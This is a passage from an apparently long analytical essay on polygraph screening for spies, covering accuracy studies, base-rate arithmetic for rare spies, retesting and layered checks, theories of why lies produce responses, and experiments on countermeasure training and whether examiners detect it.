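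Each percentage is the average of the share of liars who failed and the share of truthful people who passed, so it is not directly comparable with the accuracy index. The percentages also exclude inconclusive results, which made up 11 per cent of the single-issue tests and 12.5 per cent of the others.

Gougler and colleagues reported problems with the studies of two techniques that had reported accuracy of over 99 per cent, and left both techniques out of their survey's averages. The developers of each technique, who had an interest in its success, had run the studies and taken part in them. For one technique, the survey team first received data only on the cases that the scorers had got right. For the other, a study reported perfect accuracy after removing a truthful participant who had made a false confession.

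The survey team also listed reasons why its averages might be too high, including the reliance on confessions and researchers' tendency not to publish disappointing results. The association had planned to require an average accuracy of at least 80 per cent even for investigative tests. Near the end of the survey, its board set a much lower standard for screening techniques, which only had to do significantly better than chance.

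Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little. They argued that polygraph supporters had misrepresented the 2003 review by citing it as evidence of 90 per cent accuracy, when the committee had described the quality of the research as low. They also said that the error rate of the comparison question test was still unknown.

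They also revived Iacono's thought experiment about confessions. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), an article in the American Polygraph Association's journal, tried to rebut it. The thought experiment can't show that the polygraph is no better than chance, and the laboratory studies are good evidence that it is better. But the thought experiment does show why a field study based on confessions can report high accuracy whether or not the test is accurate.

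Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) later published a much larger analysis, *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, which combined 138 data sets with 11,053 decisions. More than 40 per cent of the data sets had appeared since the 2003 committee finished collecting studies. Honts and his colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's true status and the test result, counting inconclusive results as halfway between a pass and a fail. The average correlation was 0.69, which they converted to an accuracy index of 0.91.

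Honts and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the stakes. The correlation was 0.61 in experiments that offered no incentive, 0.65 in those with some incentive and 0.76 in field studies. From this they argued that laboratory studies slightly underestimate real accuracy, the opposite of what the 2003 committee had concluded. But confessions could produce the same pattern by inflating the accuracy measured in field studies. Honts and colleagues acknowledged that almost all the field studies depended on confessions, and called the sameness of the studies' methods disturbing.

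Two of the field studies avoided the problem with confessions by using pairs of people who had given contradictory accounts, so that at least one person in each pair had to be lying. They calculated the test's accuracy from how often the two results conflicted. Their correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, no lower than those of the other field studies. This is the best answer so far to the objection, but it comes from only two studies, and the critics dispute the method.

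Honts and colleagues also warned that a good average does not guarantee good practice. In a criminal case, an FBI supervisor testified that the bureau put great emphasis on not missing liars, cared little about failing truthful people and treated inconclusive results as deceptive. Honts had calculated that 83 per cent of innocent people would face interrogation under this policy.

The two sides disagree more about whether to trust the accuracy figures than about the figures themselves. An index of 0.91 is at the top of the middle range that the 2003 committee reported for its studies. Honts and colleagues left out broad pre-employment screening tests, so their analysis does not extend to hiring, even if they are right about incident tests. Gougler and colleagues included screening techniques, but an agency cannot use their 85 per cent figure to work out how many of the spies on its staff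 would pass.

Two British professors were still having this argument in *The Polygraph*, a debate that CREST, a security research centre, recorded no earlier than mid-2025. The psychologist Aldert Vrij complained that practitioners quote accuracy rates of 80 to 90 per cent from tests about specific incidents as if they applied to much vaguer tests. He was mainly criticising the regular testing of sex offenders, but security screening also uses general questions. The psychiatrist Don Grubin, who helped to introduce that testing in Britain, replied that the 2003 review had reported 80 to 90 per cent accuracy for single-issue tests and that nothing better had appeared since. The committee had reported accuracy indexes in roughly that range, but had warned readers not to treat them as percentages of correct results.

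Grubin and Vrij also disagreed about whether anyone can explain why the test works. Grubin said that people respond more strongly to events they have experienced than to mere accusations. Vrij thought there was no solid theory behind comparison questions, and compared relying on them to running an airport scanner without knowing which dangerous materials it could detect. They agreed that the relevant-irrelevant test is poor.

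### Brain measurement, computer scoring and other alternatives

The 2003 committee also considered possible replacements for the polygraph. It concluded that some showed promise, but none had yet outperformed the polygraph and none was likely to replace it for screening in the near term.

Brain measurement had the strongest basis in theory, because lying starts in the brain and only indirectly affects sweating or breathing. Researchers can record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp or use a scanner to see which areas are active. In 2003 this work was at a very early stage. The committee was confident that nobody would detect lies in real time this way within ten years, and did not know whether anyone ever would. It added that people might learn to beat brain-based tests too.

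Since then, brain recordings have done best in concealed information tests. When a person recognises a meaningful item among similar ones, the brain produces an electrical response, the P300, about a third of a second or more later. Pooled results from many experiments suggest the P300 reveals recognition better than sweating, breathing or heart rate does. But the examiner still needs a known fact to ask about, which ordinary screening lacks. Even in Japan, the only country where police use concealed information tests widely, Honts and colleagues estimated that police used them in only about 0.6 per cent of criminal investigations in 2018.

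The committee expected computer scoring to bring a modest gain in accuracy at best. In theory, a program can use more of the information in a chart than a human scorer and weight each part better. In 2003 nobody had shown that this made the test more accurate. Programs' scores now agree closely with those of competent examiners, but that agreement does not make the verdicts more accurate. Changes to the scoring rules have made little difference either. Gougler and colleagues found almost the same accuracy for the Test of Espionage and Sabotage under the traditional seven-point scale and a newer system. Better scoring can't remove the ambiguity in a general question or show why the question troubled the person.

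The committee also saw some potential in voice, facial expression and other aspects of behaviour. But *Lie Detection*, a later review in a psychology journal, reports that people can barely detect lies from how someone looks and acts. They do better with systematic analysis of what a person says and with physiological or brain measurements, but all these methods fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

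The committee thought the best short-term prospect was to combine several imperfect measures or apply them one after another, as doctors do when they follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate and expensive one. It found no serious research on this approach in security screening, and no test more accurate than the polygraph was available to give people who failed it.

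## Why a test for rare spies misses them or accuses loyal staff

Almost everyone who takes a screening polygraph is loyal, so even a fairly accurate test will either fail a great many loyal people or let most of the spies pass. The National Research Council illustrated the problem with an imaginary agency of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than its committee thought polygraph screening could achieve, so a real agency would face a worse choice.

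### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The agency has to choose a threshold. Under a strict one, fairly weak signs of deception are enough for a fail. Under a lenient one, only very strong signs are. The National Research Council gave results for three settings:

| | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 | 340 | 39 |
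| Loyal staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,650 | 9,951 |

With the strict threshold, 1,606 people fail, and eight of them, or about 1 in 200, are spies. The polygraph can't show which eight, so the agency would have to investigate everyone who failed. With the lenient threshold, only 41 people fail and about 1 in 20 is a spy. An agency could investigate 41 people, but eight spies would pass and keep their jobs and access to secrets.

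The lenient test correctly classifies 99.5 per cent of the staff and the strict one only 84 per cent, but an agency that tested nobody and assumed everyone was loyal would correctly classify 99.9 per cent.

Police get much better results from the same test because far more of the people they test are guilty. If they give it to 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, and use the strict threshold, 4,800 people fail and 4,000 of those are guilty. The test is no more accurate, and it still fails 16 per cent of innocent people. Success in criminal cases is therefore no reason to expect success in screening.

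Nobody knows the true base rate of spies. The committee chose 1 in 1,000 only as an illustration, and it may be too high. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents it had ever employed. If ten of those agents had been major spies, the base rate would be 1 in 10,000, and about 2,000 loyal people would fail at the strict threshold for every spy caught.

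With a less accurate test, the agency would have to fail more loyal employees to catch the same number of spies. To catch eight of the ten spies, it would have to fail 3,616 loyal employees if the test had an accuracy index of 0.80. At 0.70 it would have to fail 5,072, more than half its staff.

### Deriving the figures from two bell curves

The committee's figures come from a simple statistical model. The polygraph scores of loyal staff form a bell curve, with most people near the average and few at the extremes. The spies' scores form another bell curve of the same width but with a higher average. The curves overlap, so some loyal people score higher than some spies. Anyone who scores above the threshold fails, whether loyal or a spy.

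The accuracy index determines how far apart the two averages are. Statisticians measure such distances in standard deviations, a unit of spread; about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its average. Call the distance between the averages *d*. If someone picks a spy and a loyal employee at random and subtracts the loyal employee's score from the spy's, the result will be *d* on average, with a standard deviation of √2, because both scores vary. The accuracy index, *A*, is the chance that the result is above zero:

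*A* = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For *A* to be 0.90, *d*/√2 must be about 1.28, so *d* is about 1.81. The average spy would then score about 1.81 standard deviations higher than the average loyal employee.

To catch 80 per cent of the spies, the agency must set the threshold 0.84 standard deviations below the spies' average, which is 0.97 above the loyal average (1.81 − 0.84). About 16.6 per cent of loyal staff, or roughly 1,656 people, score higher than that. To catch only 20 per cent, the agency sets the threshold 0.84 above the spies' average, which is 2.65 above the loyal average. About 0.4 per cent of loyal staff, or 40 people, score higher than that.

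These results are close to the published 1,598 and 39. The committee may have rounded, since 1,598 is 16 per cent of 9,990 to the nearest person. In an appendix, the National Research Council gives 208 false positives for each spy caught, which makes 1,664 for eight spies. The committee warned readers not to take the numbers literally, because it had chosen the model for its simplicity, but it expected any credible alternative to give results of the same order of magnitude.

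### What a pass is worth

An agency that uses the polygraph to decide whom to trust needs to know how likely it is that a person who passed is a spy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

chance that a passer is a spy = (share of spies who pass × base rate) ÷ share of all staff who pass

Under the strict threshold, the chance that someone who passed is a spy is 0.2 × 0.001 ÷ 0.8394, or about 1 in 4,200. Counting people gives the same answer, since 2 of the 8,394 who passed are spies. Under the lenient threshold, 8 of the 9,959 who passed are spies, or about 1 in 1,245.

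Before the test, a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. A pass under the strict threshold cuts that chance to about a quarter, which is useful information. A pass under the lenient threshold lowers it by only a fifth. Almost all the confidence the agency can have in someone who passes this way comes from the rarity of spies, which it already knew about before the test.

The National Research Council talked to polygraph and counterintelligence staff at several agencies, including the FBI, and reported a widespread belief among officials that someone who passes the test is "cleared" of suspicion.

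So far the example has treated spies as ordinary liars, but a spy who has trained for the test, or who feels no guilt about spying, may be harder to catch. Nobody has measured how much harder, so this example assumes that the strict threshold catches 40 per cent of such spies instead of 80 per cent. If all ten spies are of this kind, four fail and six pass. The loyal staff have had no training, so 1,598 of them still fail. About 1 in 1,400 of the people who pass is now a spy, and the agency accuses about 400 loyal people for each spy it catches.

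The lenient threshold would do even worse. If preparation lowers every spy's score by the same amount, it would catch fewer than 3 per cent of prepared agents in the two-curve model. The agency would then learn almost nothing from a pass. Pre-recruited agents are the spies most likely to be prepared, because their foreign service can train them before they apply.

### Testing the same person again

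When an agency retests its staff, its chance of catching a spy it missed the first time depends on why the spy passed.

If a test that misses 20 per cent of spies is given twice, and the two results are independent, 4 per cent of spies (20 per cent of 20 per cent) will pass both times. But if one fail is enough to put a person under suspicion, about 29 per cent of loyal staff will fail at least once, or more than 2,900 people in the imaginary agency.

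If instead the same trait lets a spy pass every time, the results are fully correlated. The second test catches nobody new, and the two together still miss 20 per cent of spies. A spy who is calm about espionage during the first test will probably be calm about it six months later, and one who has learned to control the readings will still be able to do so.

The truth is probably between these extremes. Imagine that 20 of every 100 spies pass the first test, 15 because of a lasting trait and 5 by luck. A second test will catch nearly all of the lucky five but none of the other 15, so the miss rate falls from 20 per cent to just over 15. Further tests can't bring it below 15. The National Research Council pointed out that when any tests are combined, the more their results depend on each other, the less new information each one adds.

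### The fail rates that agencies reported

The agencies' own figures suggest that they used lenient thresholds. In its *Annual Polygraph Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2001, the Department of Defense counted 8,784 people who took a counterintelligence-scope test. Of these, 8,494 showed no significant response and volunteered nothing of substance. The other 290, about 3 per cent, showed a significant response, gave substantive information, or both.

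The department reported that 262 of the 290 made an admission and then resolved every issue in further testing, while 26 made an admission and still appeared deceptive. By the time of the report, officials had cleared 271 people and were still considering 19, and nobody had lost access to secrets.

The FBI began testing more of its staff after it arrested the agent Robert Hanssen for espionage in 2001. Its director said that fewer than 1 per cent of about 700 people tested had results that the bureau could not resolve.

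It is possible to estimate from such figures how many spies a test would catch. Nearly everyone who fails is loyal, so the overall fail rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. That gives the position of the threshold on the loyal curve, and the spies' curve then gives the sensitivity. The National Research Council did this for three levels of accuracy:

| Share of people who fail | Spies caught if the index is 0.90 | If it is 0.80 | If it is 0.70 |
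|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent, as at the Defense Department | 48% | 25% | 14% |
| 1 per cent, roughly as at the FBI | 30% | 13% | 7% |

The Defense Department's screening may have been less sensitive than the table suggests, because most of the 290 went on to pass. If only the 26 who still appeared deceptive count as fails, the fail rate is 0.3 per cent. On the same curves, the test would then catch about 17 per cent of spies if its accuracy index were 0.90 and 6 per cent if it were 0.80. These estimates are rough, since discussing an admission and testing again is not quite the same as raising the threshold.

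It is more likely that few people failed because the threshold was lenient than because the test was very accurate and there were few spies to find. To catch 80 per cent of spies while failing only 3 per cent of loyal staff, a test would need an accuracy index of about 0.97, higher than in most of the studies that the 2003 review collected.

Such a threshold can be unwritten. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, which the National Research Council describes, six examiners rated the same 30 charts on an eight-point scale of guilt. With the same cut-off applied to all six examiners' ratings, the strictest would have failed 76 per cent of the innocent people and the most lenient 27 per cent.

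The National Research Council committee also considered what would have happened if Hanssen had taken three such tests during his 15 years of spying. If the accuracy index is 0.80 and 1 per cent of people fail, each test misses 87 per cent of spies. Three independent tests would all miss the same spy about 66 per cent of the time, and more often if their results were correlated. The committee judged that the tests would most likely never have caught Hanssen unless their accuracy index was around 0.90, which it thought too optimistic.

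Later figures show a similar pattern. Describing a Defense Department study, the Federation of American Scientists (2012) wrote that most employee screening tests produced no significant response. By then the department was giving more than 43,000 polygraph tests, over twice as many as a decade earlier, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD Intel Agencies Stand by Polygraph Procedures* (2012).

Agencies have good reasons to avoid strict thresholds for serving staff. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years. A commission led by former FBI director William Webster called the effect on morale devastating.

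An agency usually loses less by rejecting a loyal applicant than by sidelining a trained officer, so the committee thought a stricter threshold could make sense in hiring. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the FBI normally does not hire applicants whose tests indicate deception, but it takes no action against employees on the basis of a polygraph alone. A spy recruited before being hired therefore faces a greater risk from a test that indicates deception when applying than from any later one.

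### Why medicine can screen for rare diseases

Doctors also screen large numbers of healthy people for rare conditions, and most of those whose first test is positive turn out to be well. The National Research Council found that this works in medicine because either the screening test is far more accurate than the polygraph or doctors have a more accurate follow-up test for those people.

In breast cancer screening, a mammogram is fairly cheap but gives many false alarms, so a doctor can follow it with a biopsy, which examines the tissue itself. Because the biopsy corrects most of the false alarms, the doctor can flag mammograms that show even weak signs of cancer, and so miss fewer cancers.

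The imaginary agency could do the same if it had a follow-up test that correctly classified 99 per cent of spies and 99 per cent of loyal people. It would use the strict threshold and give the second test to all 1,606 people who failed the first. All eight spies would almost certainly fail again, along with about 16 loyal people. One in three of the remaining suspects would be a spy, and the agency could investigate each of them thoroughly.

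The committee knew of no such test for spies. Agencies instead rely on detailed investigations, which are expensive and often can't settle the question. An investigator who finds nothing may be dealing with a loyal employee or a careful spy, whereas a biopsy that finds healthy tissue is good evidence of health. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General learned that some FBI employees had kept working after inconclusive or deceptive polygraph results because a follow-up investigation had not corroborated those results. Most such people are surely innocent, but the procedure would also clear a spy who left no traces.

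Repeating the polygraph is less useful than a better test would be. Even if the second result were independent of the first, about 256 of the 1,598 loyal people would fail again, and one or two of the eight spies would probably pass. In practice, a loyal person who failed because the word "espionage" frightened her may well fail again for the same reason.

An agency can also raise the base rate of spies among the people it tests by testing only those it has some reason to suspect. With an index of 0.90 and the strict threshold, the number of loyal people who fail for each spy caught falls from 208 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to 21 at 1 in 100 and about 2 at 1 in 10. The Energy Department moved toward this approach in 2006 with a rule requiring a specific cause for testing. But this approach misses spies who have aroused no suspicion, and a well-prepared agent recruited before being hired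 may be one of them.

### The polygraph as one layer among several

Defenders of screening reply that no agency relies on the polygraph alone. In *Polygraph Accuracy, Base Rates and Predictive Value Explained*, Ashcroft (2026), a practising examiner, accepts the arithmetic of testing for rare conditions. He argues that a failed screening test is a reason to investigate further and that any result is one part of a wider assessment. The 2003 committee likewise said that agencies should use a failed test only to trigger a detailed investigation.

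The Defense Department's 2001 report offered some evidence that the polygraph adds to other checks. It described ten people who had revealed significant information during their tests. Security staff had previously interviewed and investigated all ten without discovering it. One employee admitted that he used to take classified material home once or twice a month because he lacked time to read it at work.

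These cases show that a polygraph session can bring out facts that other checks missed, but they are weak evidence that it catches spies. Most of the information concerned classified material at home and unauthorised foreign contacts, and it usually came out in conversation with the examiner. The chart would have to catch a spy who admits nothing, and the department's figures imply that its sensitivity is low.

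How much an extra layer helps also depends on whether it misses the same spies as the other layers. Suppose a background investigation catches five of ten spies, and the polygraph's errors are independent of the investigation's. With the lenient threshold, the polygraph will catch one of the remaining five. With the strict threshold it will catch four, but about 1,600 loyal people will also fail. The National Research Council accepted that a polygraph too weak to use alone might still be useful alongside other checks, provided that its results are independent enough of theirs.

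That condition is doubtful for pre-recruited agents. A foreign service that chooses someone with a clean record can also prepare that person for the polygraph, so the agents who get through the background investigation may also be the hardest for the polygraph to catch. Ana Montes got through both, so both layers can miss the same spy, but one case isn't enough to tell how strong the correlation is.

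FBI applicants must pass both the polygraph and a background investigation, so a spy who passes one may still be caught by the other. But the National Research Council found that agencies do not normally investigate serving staff further once they pass a screening polygraph. The eight spies who pass under the lenient threshold would therefore normally face no detailed investigation.

An extra layer can even do harm if it makes people careless about the others. Suppose the lenient polygraph catches two of the ten spies and other checks catch half of the remaining eight. Four spies escape, compared with five if there were no polygraph. But if officials trust a pass so much that their other checks catch only three of the eight, five spies escape, the same number as without the polygraph.

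Some security measures do not require anyone to judge whether an employee is lying. In 2002 a commission on the Energy Department's laboratories, headed by John Hamre, recommended management and technical changes that would make espionage harder and easier to detect. The National Research Council welcomed this approach because it would limit the damage done by spies screening missed.

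## How conviction, preparation and training may weaken the test

A foreign agent may be harder to catch than an ordinary liar because the agent feels no guilt, has told the same cover story for years, or has trained to beat the test. These advantages are easy to confuse because one person can have all three, as Ana Montes probably did. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General titled its account of her recruitment "Moral Imperatives Justify Treason". When she took her test, she had hidden her allegiance for more than nine years, and Cuba had probably trained her to beat it.

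An agent can also have one advantage without the others. A man who sells secrets to pay his debts may be well trained but ashamed, and a believer may never have practised for a polygraph. Guilt and rehearsal affect a person's state of mind before the test starts, whereas countermeasures are deliberate attempts to change the result.

### Why a lie should produce a response

Nobody can give the polygraph to a large sample of known spies. The National Research Council therefore argued that confidence in security screening requires a sound theory of why the test works, as well as experiments on other people. Researchers have proposed several theories, which lead to different predictions about a committed agent.

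One theory is that liars respond because they fear punishment, so the response should be strongest when they see a good chance of being caught and expect serious consequences. On this theory, believing in the cause makes no difference, since an agent who thinks spying is right still faces prison. But an agent should respond less if his own service has taught him that the machine is easy to fool, because he will be less afraid of being caught.

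According to conflict theory, which Davis described in 1961, the response comes from two opposing tendencies. A lifetime of answering truthfully inclines the person to tell the truth, while the circumstances incline them to deny it, and the conflict produces a larger response than either tendency would alone. An agent who has denied his allegiance for years may feel less inclined to tell the truth about it, and so respond less. But Ben-Shakhar pointed out in 1977 that people respond to significant questions even when they don't answer aloud, which is hard to explain as a conflict over what to say.

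According to conditioning theory, a relevant question triggers an emotion that the person learned to associate with lying while growing up. In another version, the emotion comes from the offence itself. A killer may have reacted so strongly at the time that any mention of the killing brings back some of that emotion. Espionage often lacks such an intense moment. A Cuban official recruited Montes over dinner, and if she never felt that she was doing wrong, the theory predicts a weak response.

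According to orienting theory, people react to whatever matters to them personally, even without fear or guilt, as when a guest at a noisy party hears her own name from across the room. A question about espionage matters to a spy whatever he thinks of his cause, so conviction should not protect him. However, this response fades with repetition, a process called habituation. The National Research Council inferred that misses may be particularly likely among "the most sophisticated and well-prepared examinees".

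The committee found no detailed polygraph research on the theories behind the comparison question test. No mock-crime study had independently checked the basic assumption that relevant questions disturb liars more than comparison questions do. The Defense Department's polygraph school had used orienting theory to justify the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, but the committee did not take this justification seriously because examiners' practice contradicts the theory. Examiners review the questions with the person before the test, which should weaken the response they are looking for. They also choose comparison questions that provoke a reaction, although the theory calls for bland ones.

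### Guilt and temperament

Psychopaths feel little guilt, but three studies did not find their lies harder to detect. Hammond (1980) staged a mock crime and compared psychopaths, alcoholics and ordinary people. Raskin and Hare (1978) and Patrick and Iacono (1989) compared psychopathic prison inmates with other inmates. The results suggest that a liar can fail the test without feeling guilty, though the National Research Council warned that research on personality was too sparse to rule out an effect.

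Studies of psychopaths are weaker evidence about a committed spy. A psychopath presumably feels as little guilt about the subject of the comparison question as about the crime, so any loss of response should affect both questions. A believer may have an ordinary conscience about everything except the cause. She might feel bad about once stealing from a colleague but comfortable about passing secrets to Havana. That combination could make her look truthful, and those studies do not test it.

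Researchers have also studied whether temperament affects the results. In a 1980 experiment by Giesen and Rollison, people with low anxiety showed little sweating response in a concealed information test whether they were guilty or innocent, while anxious people who were guilty responded strongly. In two studies published the same year, Waid and Orne detected fewer lies by people whose sweat glands were naturally less active. A later comparison-question study for the Defense Department's polygraph school found no such relationship. Bradley and Rettinger (1992) also found no difference between people who habitually monitor how they come across to others, a habit that might help a spy, and people who do not.

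A foreign service that could choose calm recruits might therefore gain something, but the studies disagree and they all concerned specific incidents.

### Practised lies, stakes and belief in the machine

There is even less evidence on rehearsal. The National Research Council said that a scientific basis for the polygraph would have to address, among other questions, how rehearsed lies differ from spontaneous ones. Ordinary mock-crime experiments can't answer this because the lies are too new. Volunteers often meet the examiner less than an hour after the supposed crime, whereas by 1994 Montes had been living with her lie for most of a decade.

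An experimenter could study part of the problem by giving volunteers a false biography, having some live with it for several months, and comparing their polygraph results with those of others who learned it on the morning of the test. This would not reproduce a real agent's loyalty to another country.

Researchers have studied the stakes more. If fear of punishment drives the response, a spy facing prison should be easier to catch than a student who stands to lose a ten-dollar bonus. Kircher and colleagues analysed 14 studies in 1988 and found higher accuracy where people had an incentive to pass. But they counted bonuses as small as $5 as strong incentives, and only one study offered anything stronger than a $20 bonus. The studies with incentives also tended to differ from the rest in other ways, such as who the volunteers were. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad later combined 169 experimental conditions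 from 80 laboratory studies of concealed information tests, and also found better detection when people had money or instructions to motivate them. The National Research Council found no such pattern in its own set of studies. Honts, Thurber and Handler did find one in 2021, but their high-stakes cases came from field studies that mostly relied on confessions.

Higher stakes may not make a screening test more accurate anyway, because they should frighten loyal employees as well as spies.

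Belief in the polygraph is easier to study. Bradley and Janisse (1981) gave 192 students, half of whom had committed a mock theft, three card tests before the real one. They told the students that the polygraph had detected their card in none, one, two or all three of these tests. The sweating response separated thieves from innocent students better in the real test when students had been told of more detections. Heart rate and pupil size showed no such effect. The result gives some support to the fear theory and suggests that an agent who has learned to distrust the polygraph may be harder to catch, even without using any trick to beat it.

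In a later experiment, however, confidence did little to help liars pass. Seven men whom the researchers had taught about the test predicted, before they knew their results, that the examiner would judge them innocent, but only one was right. These men had just $10 at stake, so their confidence is a poor guide to a trained agent's.

### The baseline problem

Because people's bodies differ so much, the test compares one person's own responses with one another. This raises the question of how well that comparison works when the person has been deceiving everyone for years.

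Being calm about everything helps a spy less than being calm only about espionage. Suppose an ordinary liar's response measures 8 on the espionage question and 5 on the comparison question. The stronger response to the espionage question indicates deception. A spy who is calm about everything might respond half as strongly to both questions, at 4 and 2.5. The difference is smaller but still indicates deception, so the worst likely outcome for the agency is an inconclusive chart. A spy who is calm only about espionage might respond at 4 and 5, and would look truthful.

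When a spy takes a polygraph, the test usually compares two lies, one about espionage and one about something like petty theft, so it doesn't depend on a truthful baseline. He can pass if the lie about espionage troubles him less than the lie about petty theft, even if he still knows the difference between truth and falsehood. The older relevant-irrelevant format does use a truthful baseline, but even a career spy can provide one because he has no reason to lie about whether today is Friday.

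There are good reasons to think that a contrast usually survives. An undercover agent tells the truth about most things most of the time. He deceives people mainly by turning up for work and behaving normally. Hardly anyone asks him outright whether he is a spy, let alone during a polygraph test, so he may have practised that lie much less than his cover story. Familiar things can also remain significant, as when people turn round at the sound of their own names. A spy also knows that a wrong answer could mean prison.

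The main argument for a weaker contrast is habituation. Ben-Shakhar proposed that people sort questions into relevant and neutral ones, and that repetition weakens the response to each group separately. If so, an agent who has gone over questions about espionage many times could get used to them but still react normally to other questions. Routine retesting by the agency might have the same effect.

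Long concealment probably shrinks the contrast without removing it, but no experiment has measured the reduction. Even a small reduction could matter under a lenient threshold, which already lets many ordinary liars pass.

### What training achieved in experiments

The effect of countermeasures is better documented. The earliest of the experiments on them, *The effects of simple physical countermeasures on the physiological detection of deception* (1982), a thesis at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, divided 48 psychology students into an innocent group and three guilty ones. Two of the guilty groups received simple coaching, and everyone could earn credit towards their grades by passing. The coaching did not change how often the examiner got the verdict wrong.

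Rovner (1986), in *The Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception for Subjects With Prior Knowledge*, separated information from practice. He recruited 84 men through a newspaper advertisement, but 12 dropped out or had to be excluded. Half of the remaining 72 stole a ring from a secretary's desk. A third of the men then learned nothing about the test. Another third spent 40 minutes with a booklet and a recording that explained how the test worked and how people might try to beat it. The rest received the same material and took two practice tests, after which they could look at their own charts and discuss them with an experimenter. Someone who knew nothing about the men scored the final charts:

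| Preparation | Liars who passed | Truthful men who failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Information | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Information and practice | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

Information alone did not help the liars, even though most of the men who received it could then tell the relevant questions from the comparison questions. Practice may have helped, but the groups were small, and the average scores of the three groups of liars did not differ significantly. The clearest effect was on the truthful men. Those who had practised scored significantly worse than the others, perhaps because the comparison questions no longer worried them.

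*Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test* describes an experiment with the Test of Espionage and Sabotage in which some participants had a week to study a book about the test and possible countermeasures. Access to the book did not affect the test's validity, though only ten of the 40 participants both lied and had the book.

Personal coaching was much more effective. Honts et al. (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, recruited 120 people from the general public. Twenty were innocent and 100 were guilty of a mock crime. The researchers trained 80 of the guilty people to beat the test, and about half of those 80 succeeded. The examiner used the same methods as field examiners.

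This was one of a series of experiments that began with a paper by Honts, Hodes and Raskin in 1985. Summarizing the series, Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) reported in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* that about half of the liars beat the test after expert training. The researchers had designed the training to imitate a hostile intelligence service preparing an agent to get past American security screening. A 1996 experiment with 40 people, *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, found that coaching also made participants harder to detect with the concealed information test, which is otherwise better protected against error than the comparison question test.

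Untrained attempts to beat the polygraph have failed in experiments. In the 2001 experiment, 96 of the 192 participants stole an envelope containing a dollar, and 86 of those 96 later said they had tried to influence the result. Their attempts made no significant difference to their scores. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, examined untrained attempts among 65 people in four mock-crime experiments. Nearly two-thirds of the liars had tried something, and none of those who did passed.

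Honts and colleagues interpreted these results as favourable to the polygraph, because the only demonstrated threat came from hands-on training by an expert, which they thought an ordinary criminal suspect was unlikely to get. This is much less reassuring for an intelligence agency than for the police, since the agency's most dangerous applicants are backed by a foreign service that could train them.

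The training results also have weaknesses. Most of them come from Honts and his collaborators, and the National Research Council wanted other laboratories to confirm them. Honts has defended the polygraph's accuracy elsewhere, so hostility to the test probably does not explain his findings. But the volunteers had little to lose, and they did not face a skilled interrogator determined to get a confession. Few of the experiments checked whether the training changed the bodily responses it targeted, so it is hard to say why the training worked. The Council's committee thought the effect could be larger or smaller in real examinations.

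### Whether examiners notice

Examiners commonly say they can spot countermeasures from a person's behaviour or from the chart. If they can, a trained agent runs a serious risk, because several agencies told the National Research Council that they may treat someone caught using countermeasures like someone who fails the test.

The 2001 experiment tested this claim with three instructors from the Defense Department's polygraph school. They read all the charts and rated how likely each person was to have tried to influence the result. Their ratings had essentially no relationship to what people had done (the average correlation was −0.01), and the instructors hardly agreed with one another. They decided 44 times that someone had used countermeasures, and in almost half of those cases the person was innocent of the theft.

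These untrained attempts did not help the liars and may have left little to see on a chart. Trained attempts are the greater concern, and Honts et al. reported that they were also hard to detect, both by observation and with instruments. The National Research Council noted one early study in which examiners did better, and some evidence that movement sensors can detect some kinds of countermeasure. It found no evidence that examiners can detect purely mental ones. Better training for examiners might help, but no study the committee reviewed had tested this.

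In the 1988 study no innocent participant had tried to influence the test, but in the 2001 study nearly half had. The attempts hurt their scores, which averaged −3.9 on a scale where negative numbers point to deception, compared with +4.6 for innocent people who had done nothing. The 2001 results contradict a sergeant in the Ohio State Highway Patrol, who testified in 1999 that people use countermeasures only "to cover deception". Spies are so rare in security screening that almost everyone an examiner catches using countermeasures will be loyal.

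### Agents trained by an intelligence service

No published study has tested real agents trained by an intelligence service. Laboratory volunteers received brief coaching, while a foreign service can spend months training one person. The National Research Council asked federal agencies for any classified research on countermeasures, and some of its members attended a classified briefing, but they learned of none. The council saw "enough empirical research to justify concern that successful countermeasures may be learnable" and thought serious spies with time and support were the most likely to master them, but it did not conclude that such training reliably works.

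There is some historical evidence that intelligence services tried to prepare their agents for the test. *Soviet polygraph* (Shapovalov, 2025) draws on the recollections of former officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service. In 1970 the KGB printed a classified booklet on American polygraph practice, with advice for agents who might have to take a test. Five years later it set up a laboratory that, among other work, prepared its own people to pass polygraph tests abroad. Valery Korovin, who joined in 1979, recalled that his colleagues had by then more or less completed a training method. If this is right, the former CIA examiner Sullivan was wrong to think that only Czech intelligence trained its agents at that time.

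The same history contains evidence in the polygraph's favour. According to the officers, the KGB took up the subject in the late 1960s because polygraph tests had exposed several highly trained East German agents. Sullivan's Czech double agent had also prepared but was caught. Around the same time, the KGB advised on a Soviet spy film in which a committed patriot beats the lie detector through strength of will. Shapovalov regards the scene as propaganda. The KGB's private interest in training suggests that it did not think conviction was enough to beat the test.

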